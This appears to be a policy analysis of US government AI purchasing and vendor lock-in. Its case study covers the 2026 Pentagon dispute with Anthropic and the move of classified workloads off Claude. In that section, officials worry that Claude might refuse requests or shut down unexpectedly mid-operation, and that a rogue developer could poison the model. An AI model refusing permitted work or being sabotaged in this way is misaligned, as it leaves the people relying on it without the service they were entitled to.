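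Garland now considers those figures too low. In the 2025 paper *Defeating Vendor Lock-in and Gaining Pricing Power*, Garland argues that many purchases recorded as fully competitive are "zombie competitions" that the incumbent has won before they begin. The agency asks for a named product "or equivalent," so the tender is legally open. But makers of rival products conclude that the agency does not want them and stay away, leaving resellers of the named product to compete with one another.

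Garland estimates that a reseller's margin on a large order is probably only 1 or 2 percent. On a $100 million order, the resellers would be competing over $1 million or $2 million, and the software maker would set the price of the rest. The biggest example in the paper is the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose previous Microsoft contract cost about $533 million a year. Its new contract commits an average of $940 million a year for five years, and Garland found no sign that the department had considered another product.

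GAO has rejected the argument that this kind of tender is a disguised sole-source award. In a decision reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *Protest Denial Decision Posted*, a company called FCN made that argument against a "brand name or equal" purchase by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. GAO disagreed because the solicitation told bidders that the agency would consider an equal product. FCN also complained that the agency had not described which features an equal product must have, but GAO rejected this complaint as too late because FCN could have seen the omission before the deadline for bids. A maker of a rival product can therefore insist on a fair description, but it has to do so before bids are due and be willing to compete with a product the agency already uses.

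Bloomberg Law's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026) reported that the reseller Minburn Technology Group was challenging an $11.4 billion Navy agreement with Dell for cloud subscriptions and Microsoft licenses. Minburn, which had been part of the team that moved the Interior Department to Microsoft, said the government told it only after the award that Microsoft products were mandatory. If that is true, the Navy broke a basic rule of tendering, but a win for Minburn could still leave the Navy buying Microsoft products from a different reseller.

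The Pentagon has also been combining its purchases. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract* describes a five-year agreement that replaces separate deals, so that officials can negotiate for the whole organization. This should give the Pentagon more leverage over price, but its threat to leave Microsoft becomes less believable if leaving would mean moving every part of the organization at once.

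Garland's evidence has clear limits. NetChoice sponsored the 2023 study, and Garland thanks it for supporting the 2025 paper. Microsoft's competitors would gain if agencies followed the advice. The newer estimate, that real competition would save $3 billion a year, assumes that prices would fall 15 percent on $20 billion of spending, a figure Garland describes as a best guess. Because federal records often omit the product, Garland had to search free-text fields for brand names.

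The poor records are themselves part of the problem, and a 2024 GAO report independently supports Garland on this. It found that none of the nine agencies examined had fully worked out whether it was buying too many or too few of its five most widely used software licenses. An agency that does not know what software it uses cannot easily tell a rival what to replace. The rise in single-bidder tenders in Europe is also hard to interpret, because a single bid doesn't show why other companies stayed away. They may have expected the incumbent to win, or the contract may have been too small or too specialized to interest them.

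### Contracts that outlast AI models

Unlike buyers of email or tax systems, buyers of AI models cannot expect the product they choose to last for most of the contract. The table applies the pace that Casey and colleagues report, about one new model a year, to the contracts above. It also compares each contract's length with the time the buyer needed to leave.

| Contract | Length | AI models it would outlast, at one a year | Time to leave |
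|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSEA, Microsoft cloud | 3 years, with options | About 3 | At least 3 years (NAVSEA's estimate) |
| USDA, Microsoft licenses | 4.5 years, with options | About 4 | 3 to 4 years (USDA's estimate) |
| Interior, Google email | Almost 8 years | About 7 | About 1 year |
| HMRC, Aspire | 13 years, with the extension | About 13 | Replacement due three years after the contract's end |

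NAVSEA would have to start leaving Microsoft on the first day of the order to finish by the time it ends. Re-competing the work at the end of the order would be much too late, because any rival that won would need another three years to rebuild the system. The same would apply to an AI system that an agency had built as thoroughly around one vendor's tools.

Bright and colleagues report that Pentagon procurement takes two to five years, while AI development cycles last months. Even the Interior Department's email purchase took about 20 months from the Microsoft-only solicitation to the award to Onix. If an AI tender took that long, the models an agency compared might be replaced before it signed a contract. In practice, the agency would be choosing a company and trusting that its later models would be as good, which favors a supplier whose record it already knows.

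Shorter contracts are of little use if nobody has prepared a replacement. NAVSEA and USDA each bought a short initial period with yearly options, so they could already leave every year. Frequent full tenders would also be expensive, and each could lead to a protest.

The short life of AI models could make switching vendors easier. When the incumbent retires a model, the agency must test a new one anyway, so moving to a rival adds the least work at that point, an opportunity that email contracts don't offer. But a model's retirement does not by itself trigger a new tender. If the next tender is three years away, the agency will probably accept the vendor's own successor model, as most of the developers in Kim's study did, and it will have to repeat the testing a year later.

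A long contract does less harm if the agency can change the model underneath the application, as the State Department did with StateChat. An agency with a five-year contract for its application could compare models every year and switch to a better one. But if the contract lets the company running the application choose the model, the agency may have no say in the comparison.

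## Which AI purchases avoid competition?

Because the agencies had issued solicitations, Google and Westwind could challenge the purchases that shut them out. But many AI tools reach agencies without a tender between rival AI makers, and this usually breaks no rules.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common each approach is. The table lists the four distinctions they drew.

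| Question | One approach | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the AI? | The agency looks for AI to meet a need. The disaster agency FEMA bought help with writing local disaster plans. | The vendor offers AI that nobody requested. GSA got a chatbot with its building-maintenance software. |
| Which rules apply? | The FAR. Homeland Security licensed face-matching software. | Rules outside the FAR. The Pentagon signed other transaction agreements. |
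| Does the agency write a new contract? | Yes. VA hired one company to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. | No. Agencies order from contracts that GSA has already negotiated. |
| What does the agency buy? | A service that the vendor keeps running, as in most of the sample. | A product, such as a piece of software. |

Officials who managed some of the most advanced systems told GAO that the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did. If they are right, a rival with a better model may still not offer a better deal.

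### Other transaction agreements

Congress lets certain agencies sign other transaction agreements, which are mostly exempt from the FAR. The Pentagon can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The statute on prototypes requires competition as far as practicable, but not full and open competition. The Pentagon may then give a company the production work without another competition if it chose that company competitively to make the prototype and the prototype succeeded.

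This suits AI vendors because an AI prototype can look much like the finished product. Thousands of staff may already be using a pilot chatbot every day when officials decide whether to buy it for the long term.

The Pentagon signed four other transaction agreements with leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, so using these agreements does not have to leave a government dependent on one vendor. According to GAO, they can attract companies that rarely sell to government and worry about losing their intellectual property or having to set up special accounting systems. But they lack many of the FAR's standard clauses, including some that let officials see a contractor's costs, so officials have to decide each time which protections to include. Rivals also have less chance to object, because GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use this kind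 of agreement.

Not every agency has this power. Homeland Security's authority had lapsed by October 2024, and the department has been trying to get it back. For its chatbot NIPRGPT, the Air Force instead worked through the nonprofit Wright Brothers Institute under a "partnership intermediary agreement."

### The one-dollar offers

GSA launched its OneGov program in April 2025 to negotiate technology prices for the whole government. That August it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSA (2025) said each participating agency could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the earlier price was $191 per user, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000.

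Agencies order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of approved vendors with agreed prices. Orders that follow the catalog's procedures legally count as full and open competition. The codified FAR lets an agency place a very low-priced order with any catalog vendor that meets its needs, without asking other vendors for prices. An agency could therefore give its entire staff one company's chatbot for $1 without comparing it with a rival's.

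OpenAI's first offer included the chatbot, 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, and training. GSA's announcement did not mention programming access, which an agency needs to build a model into its own software. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's broader offer included its AI platform and 20 percent off its cloud services. An agency that used both would depend on Google for two layers of its system, and the cloud is probably harder to replace.

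By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were due to end on September 30.

| Vendor | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | From October 2026 to December 2028, no license fee and half-price usage |
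| Anthropic | $1 | A one-month extension, then a new agreement with 40 percent off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the latest to February 28, 2027 |

GSA (2026) says that the new OpenAI agreement requires no minimum order. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports the same about Anthropic's agreement. Having no minimum makes it easier for an agency to split its work between vendors or leave one of them. But costs are harder to predict when agencies pay by usage, and a percentage discount keeps their price down only if the vendor doesn't raise its list price.

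The new prices are higher than a dollar, as the theory of switching costs predicts. They are still discounts, perhaps because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing for the same users. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agencies have still lost bargaining power. She said in a webinar that AI tools may not create technical lock-in, but people stay with what they know because moving is "such a pain."

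The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, following Anthropic's $1 offer. In October 2026, twelve days before the extended offer ended, HHS announced that it would give Anthropic a limited contract without competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS argued that only Claude was suitable because the department needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment." Rival products also cover the needs it listed, such as chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis.

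Tillipman called this a questionable use of the sole-source exception. HHS's own conduct also counts against this use. Earlier in 2026, after President Trump's order against Anthropic, HHS's Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini. In the Westwind case, GAO had refused to accept that being "already in use" made a product special.

The new contract is meant to serve HHS until it can award a planned agreement with several AI suppliers through competition. Keeping a chatbot running until then may be reasonable, but the department had known since it adopted Claude that the $1 price would end, and it could have started the competition much earlier.

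### AI inside software the agency already has

When a vendor adds an AI feature to software an agency already licenses, the change usually falls within the existing contract's scope, so the agency can start using it without a new competition. GSA officials told GAO that their maintenance-software vendor had offered a chatbot as an extra, though GSA had no defined requirement for one. GAO also counts VA's order for AI-enabled software that helps detect seizures as vendor-driven.

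An agency that gets AI this way may have a contract with no terms about AI. GAO warns that this can lead to unexpected costs and to "model drift," in which a model becomes less reliable over time. Getting AI this way also makes it harder for rivals to compete. If Microsoft added an AI assistant to software covered by its $9.69 billion Pentagon agreement, another company would have to persuade the Pentagon to pay for a second assistant.

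*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), by the ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley, warns agencies accepting cheap AI with an example from the early 2020s. After a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the government and offered a "free" security upgrade. Such an upgrade can be useful immediately, but it also gives the agency one more thing to replace if it leaves the vendor.

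### Models that come with an integrator

An integrator can usually choose whose model goes into the system it builds. A FAR clause requires some contractors to choose subcontractors competitively where practicable, but the contractor decides what is practicable. Under the Percipient.ai ruling, most rejected model makers cannot protest.

In summer 2025 the Army gave Palantir an agreement worth up to $10 billion for data integration, analytics and AI services. ExecutiveGov reports that the agreement combined 75 awards into one and that other parts of the Pentagon can also get its volume discounts. Combining the awards leaves the Army with fewer occasions to reconsider Palantir.

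Integrators also help new AI companies sell to government. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by a technology consultancy, describes FedStart, a Palantir program that handles government security approval for other vendors and charges by usage. This could let a small AI company reach agencies much sooner. But if the approval covers only the version running on Palantir's platform, an agency that left Palantir would probably need a new approval to keep using the same model. TBR also judges that the Pentagon's change from Anthropic to OpenAI strengthened Palantir's position.

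### Free trials and small purchases

Public bodies generally have to hold a formal tender only when a purchase exceeds a certain value, which a city office buying AI may never reach. At OpenAI's standard license fee of $15 per user per month, a city would pay $36,000 a year for 200 employees. A rule that depends on spending does not apply to a free trial.

OpenAI (2026) says its new agreement gives state, local and tribal governments the same free licenses and half-price usage as federal agencies. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, this widens access to about 23 million people. A small city probably gets a better price this way than it could negotiate alone. But if many cities accept the offer, each making a small purchase that no tender rule covers, they could together become dependent on one company.

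### The case for buying this way

Speed is the best argument for these routes. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, and that approval alone can take up to a year. They said that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. GSA says it started the OneGov AI offers because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase.

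Trying several products can also be a better form of competition than comparing written bids. Officials running Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding possible targets in imagery, gave fairly small contracts to several AI vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to models from several companies, and GSA runs the same performance tests on each model. One senior GSA official compared AI vendors to the search engines of the early 2000s and said agencies should avoid committing to one that could fade as AltaVista did.

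An agency that is only trying a product can still refuse a bad price. Under one proposal, AI targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the proposal, which would have been much harder to do if crews already relied on the software.

The savings from cheap offers are harder to judge. GSA credits OneGov's AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion while expanding access for roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. That is about twice the old annual price of a ChatGPT subscription, so GSA may be counting several products for each person. The government saved that much only if agencies would otherwise have bought all those products at the higher prices.

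An agency can also lose control over a tool by buying it quickly. FEMA bought its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

These routes are therefore most useful when an agency tries several products and then holds a real competition before staff depend on one of them. GAO found that no agency in its sample systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, so the next office to accept a trial may not know how the last office's trial went.

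### How much can competition rules cover?

The best US figures come from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), which counts 1,743 federal AI contracts in records from the data provider Leadership Connect. The count includes only contracts whose descriptions mention AI. The paper reports that a significant number were awarded without competition. It also reports that 87 percent of the vendors hold only one or two contracts, although a few large firms hold most of the value.

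This method can't measure how much agencies depend on particular AI companies. It misses AI features in ordinary software licenses, and spending records seldom identify whose model an integrator uses. It also gives almost no weight to the OneGov offers. If each of the first 120 orders cost $1, they would total $120, even though the tools are available to millions of people.

Civilian agencies account for 424 of the 1,743 contracts but only about $1.1 billion of the $91.8 billion potential value. Contract value can understate how much an agency depends on an AI vendor. HHS said it could not do without Claude, which it had adopted under an offer that cost almost nothing.

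The Pentagon's contracts are large enough for the ordinary competition rules to matter. But agencies have so far committed only about 8 percent of the potential value of all federal AI contracts. Any further spending under these contracts will come through later orders, options and extensions, many of which need no new tender.

Nobody can reliably say what percentage of AI dependence competition rules cover. Measured by recorded value, the rules could apply to most federal AI buying, at least when agencies award the main contract. But measured by number of users, they may cover only a small part, because agencies did not have to compare rival AI makers before accepting the offers that gave millions of employees access to chatbots.

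Agencies could produce a better estimate by listing each task that uses AI, the model it uses and the contract that pays for it. Most already publish inventories of their AI uses, but GAO had to ask officials whether the entries it picked involved contracts. The Pentagon, which accounts for nearly all the spending, does not have to publish an inventory, and GAO chose its Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

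## What happened when the Pentagon had to replace its only classified AI model?

In early 2026, Pentagon leaders learned with some alarm how far they depended on one AI model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the episode on a podcast (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). After the US raid in January that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Michael began to worry that Anthropic's Claude might fail or refuse a request during the next operation. No other AI model was approved for the military's classified networks. Michael warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and before the end of February the government had ordered the military to stop using Claude.

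### Four contracts and one approved model

On paper, the Pentagon had several AI vendors to choose from. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to build agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks largely by itself, for combat, intelligence and office work.

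Seven months later, Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The military used Claude through Palantir, which ran it on Amazon's cloud. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems.

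The other three companies could sell to the Pentagon, but several obstacles kept their models out of classified work. One was that a model must pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such systems takes months.

The contract terms did not carry over to classified work either. The three companies had lifted their usual safeguards for unclassified use, which one person told Axios would mostly involve making PowerPoint slides. Classified work raised harder questions about weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI said it would need a new or modified agreement before taking it on.

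Anthropic had also been more aggressive than its rivals, Michael said, in supplying forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer's staff and adapt the product to their tasks. Users then built on Anthropic's products. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, two people familiar with Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, said it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

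No procurement rule prevented this. A $200 million ceiling limits what the Pentagon may spend with a company but doesn't require it to try a second model on a task the first already does. CDAO announced no deadline for the other three suppliers to reach classified networks. By February 2026 the Pentagon had four suppliers but no working alternative to the model it used for classified work.

### The dispute over terms

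In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

The Pentagon held that the law limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude block one unexpectedly. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model"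 to make it fail the military.

Anthropic replied that it wanted two narrow exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military (Fortune, 2026). The company did not think that limiting the military to "lawful" uses was enough. US law restricts military surveillance of citizens but lets the military collect and analyze commercial data about them, such as their locations and web browsing.

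The two sides also disagree about why Anthropic asked Palantir, after the Maduro raid, whether the military had used Claude in it. Pentagon officials took the question as a hint that the company might cut off their access. Anthropic says the question was routine and denies that one of its executives raised concerns about the operation.

Anthropic's two limits seem to have blocked little that the military was already doing with Claude. Kahn described Claude as a chatbot that summarized information and had no connection to weapons, though it did help staff identify possible targets. The argument was mainly about future uses and who would decide on them.

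Threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract gave the Pentagon little leverage. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) compared the contract, worth up to $200 million, with the company's annual revenue of $14 billion, so the contract was at most about 1.4 percent of revenue. A supply-chain-risk designation was a much more serious threat, because the Pentagon's many suppliers would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. Anthropic had said that eight of the ten biggest US companies were customers.

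### The order and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS. Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth announced in a post that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic (quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

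The formal designation was narrower, covering the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice by email the following day. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the February 27 order. It accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" language, then added limits on surveillance after an outcry from the public and its own staff. A senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned over the same concerns Anthropic had raised. The Pentagon soon brought in xAI too and was trying to get approval for Google's model.

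### Two court cases

The Pentagon had based its designations on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the judge considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

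The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude suppliers on security grounds. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld Anthropic's exclusion 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim.

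Any company's model could fail, and Michael's fear of a rogue developer applies to OpenAI and xAI too. The Pentagon could answer that only Anthropic had shown it would insist on its own limits, but then the designation would be as much a judgment about the vendor's terms as about the security of its software.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The ruling still stood in mid-November.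 On November 20 the legal analyst Samuel Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Anthropic's victory in California did not bring Claude back for military users because the other designation remained in force.

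### Days for chatbots, months for classified networks

Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Anthropic's products. The State Department changed the model behind StateChat in about a week, and the Treasury announced within days that it was ending all use. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told its staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini or other tools instead. FedScoop reported that NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration had also stopped or planned to.

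Unlike the Pentagon's classified users, these agencies had a back-up for everyday work. Their staff mostly needed a chatbot, and they could get ChatGPT and Gemini through offers that cost each agency a dollar or less, much like the earlier offer for Claude.

However, an announced switch is weaker evidence than a completed one. In October, HHS justified a new contract with Anthropic by citing the need for continuity in its "existing Claude deployment," so at least part of the department must have kept Claude or gone back to it.

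| Organization or system | What had to change | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The model behind a chatbot | About a week |
| HHS | Staff's choice of chatbot | New instructions within days, but a Claude deployment in October |
| Maven | The model, and workflows built around it | Finished "months" before September 10, according to Michael |
| All the Pentagon's classified systems | Models, approvals, connections and users' habits | About 90 percent after 195 days, according to Michael |

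The Pentagon signed a contract for a replacement faster than it could put one into use. OpenAI had its deal on February 27, but on March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the military would need more than a month to begin replacing Claude in its operations in Iran. On June 8, more than three months after the deal, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems.

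A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. Staff then had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, get the replacement through security review, and learn how it behaved. Kahn was particularly worried about the last step, because people who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

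Reuters found that some users were deliberately delaying the switch because they thought Claude was better or expected the two sides to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for that reason. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. An agency that expects a ban to be temporary has good reason to go slowly, but it then has less of its notice period left to prepare for the new supplier.

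The Pentagon also ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products, which suggests that its own records did not show this. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove the products by September 1, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

On September 10 Michael told reporters that the move was about 90 percent complete, that Maven had moved "months ago," and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day deadline in the March order had passed on September 2, so the Pentagon was on course to finish about four weeks late unless officials had extended the deadline for some systems.

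That is still faster than some people expected. Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Department of Agriculture's estimate for leaving Microsoft also looked high. Estimates made before a switch may run high, perhaps because the people making them seldom want to leave. But the Pentagon's leaders treated this move as urgent and personally pushed it through, which few agencies could expect for an ordinary change of supplier.

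Michael's figures need some caution because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the last 10 percent may well contain the hardest cases. He had also led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the military could manage without it. Outsiders cannot inspect classified systems to see which model is running in them, or whether Palantir fully rebuilt Maven's workflows or dropped some.

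### Using the banned model in the meantime

The six-month phase-out meant that the Pentagon did not lose Claude suddenly. US forces used it in the attack on Iran on the weekend after Trump's order and kept using it afterwards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat, and talked of a smooth transition if the two sides could not agree.

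The military's work continued because Anthropic kept supplying it, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a security risk. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt or cut off access in February 2026, or if someone had found a dangerous flaw in Claude, the Pentagon would have had no approved substitute for its classified work. By its own officials' account, it would have needed weeks to begin installing one. The test is whether an agency can move a live task before a disruption causes real harm. The Pentagon probably failed that test in February, although it later managed the switch.

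Some users lost access before the phase-out ended. On June 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Western intelligence allies were warning at the time that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and the defense against them.

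The designation may not have been the only reason. Nextgov/FCW had reported earlier in June that Anthropic suspended its top models after a US export control order. In either case, an agency lost a tool because of a decision elsewhere in the same government, and a contract with the vendor could not have prevented that loss.

### What the move cost

The Pentagon declined in March to discuss the transition, and much of the evidence on its effects comes from people who spoke anonymously. One official told Reuters that staff who had relied on Claude to search large sets of data were now doing some jobs by hand in programs such as Excel. Developers lost Claude Code and the agents they had built with Anthropic's tools. One source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies could be worth more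 than $1 billion, but that figure does not show how much of the work depended on Claude.

Opinions of the replacements differ. In March a contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than both. The contractor and Michael may both be right, since models change quickly and Michael was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a product the military had been phasing out for half a year. Still, his remark is some evidence that the switch did no lasting damage.

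Another official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Most of that gap probably has more to do with the platform than the choice of model. The official complained that they could not build agents in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI website, or connect it to an inbox, and adding Claude to the site would not have fixed either problem.

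Anthropic, the supplier, says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Companies deciding whether to invest in classified work, which involves long reviews and on-site engineers, may now also consider the risk of a similar ban. If that discourages them, the government will have fewer vendors to choose from. If they instead conclude that they must accept the Pentagon's terms to enter, the Pentagon may have more vendors and less disagreement among them.

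### What procurement rules had to do with it

The usual tools of procurement law played almost no part. Nobody re-competed Anthropic's contract, and the Pentagon signed with OpenAI too quickly to have held a new tender. Anthropic sued over its exclusion, but this was not a bid protest by a company that had lost a competition. The Pentagon's flexible AI agreements probably helped, because officials could add or change a supplier without the months that a competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation would take. However, these agreements could not shorten the security approvals.

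In 2025 the Pentagon already had contracts with three alternatives to Claude, so it hardly needed the FAR's power to exclude an incumbent from a purchase. It needed a rule requiring someone to get one of them approved, connected and tested for Claude's work, and to pay for this while Claude was still working well. A budget official might have called that spending a waste of money at the time.

The most important procurement law was the 2018 security act, which let the Pentagon remove a supplier from its systems whether or not a replacement was ready.

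The switch also left the Pentagon dependent on Palantir, since Maven changed models but stayed on Palantir's platform. If a similar dispute arose with Palantir, the Pentagon would have to replace the software that made changing models manageable.

Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." Another vendor's model could just as easily have fallen behind its rivals. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies are attempts to avoid relying on one model again.

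## Can a rule requiring several vendors work?

Before the Pentagon signed AI agreements with eight companies, it signed cloud computing contracts with four vendors in December 2022. It had originally planned to give most of the cloud work to one vendor, and defended that choice in court. The four contracts have run long enough to show how the business was divided.

### The plan for a single cloud

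In 2017 the Pentagon had more than 600 separate cloud projects. It wanted one system that could share data between offices, bases and troops in the field, so it began planning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract for up to ten years and $10 billion. Notes from an early planning meeting record that Pentagon leaders were "afraid of vendor lock in," according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States* (2019). The notes also include advice not to specify that there would be a single vendor, because that would cause trouble with companies already working for the Pentagon.

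When the Pentagon asked the industry for advice, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle favored using several vendors. Microsoft warned of "a single point of failure." Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that a single vendor would make the system more consistent and easier to maintain.

The Pentagon's business case supported Amazon's position. It found that a single provider would fully meet seven of eight objectives and partly meet the eighth, while several providers would fully meet only four. But it assumed from the start that using several vendors would add complexity and cost, and it identified no disadvantage in relying on one.

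The contracting officer also argued that the winner would offer better prices if it could count on all the work, and that several clouds would create security weaknesses and make it harder to pool data for analysis. These are real drawbacks of a second supplier, and they apply to AI too.

### Why Oracle lost

Because JEDI was worth more than $112 million, the Pentagon could give it to one company only if a senior official found that a legal exception applied. Under Secretary Ellen Lord chose the exception for contracts that allow only fixed-price orders at prices set in the contract.

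Oracle challenged this choice, and the court agreed that the exception did not fit, because JEDI let the winner add new cloud services for up to ten years at prices nobody could know in advance. The Federal Circuit rejected the government's defense of the exception on appeal in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (2020).

Oracle still lost both times. Bidders needed at least three data centers in the United States, at least 150 miles apart, with services that had passed a federal security review called FedRAMP Moderate. Oracle admitted that it did not meet this condition when bids were due. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon would have kept the condition even if it had hired several vendors, so Oracle would still have had no real chance of a contract. On appeal, Oracle said it had since passed the review, but the court considered only the situation when Oracle filed its protest. The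 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oracle America Inc. v. United States*.

The Pentagon had therefore used the wrong legal ground for choosing a single vendor, but the courts let the choice stand. A company that met the security condition might have been able to show harm, but the companies best placed to bid had less reason to challenge a contract that one of them would win. Microsoft, which had argued for several vendors, won JEDI in 2019. Amazon then sued over the award, alleging political interference, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021.

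### How the four vendors shared the orders

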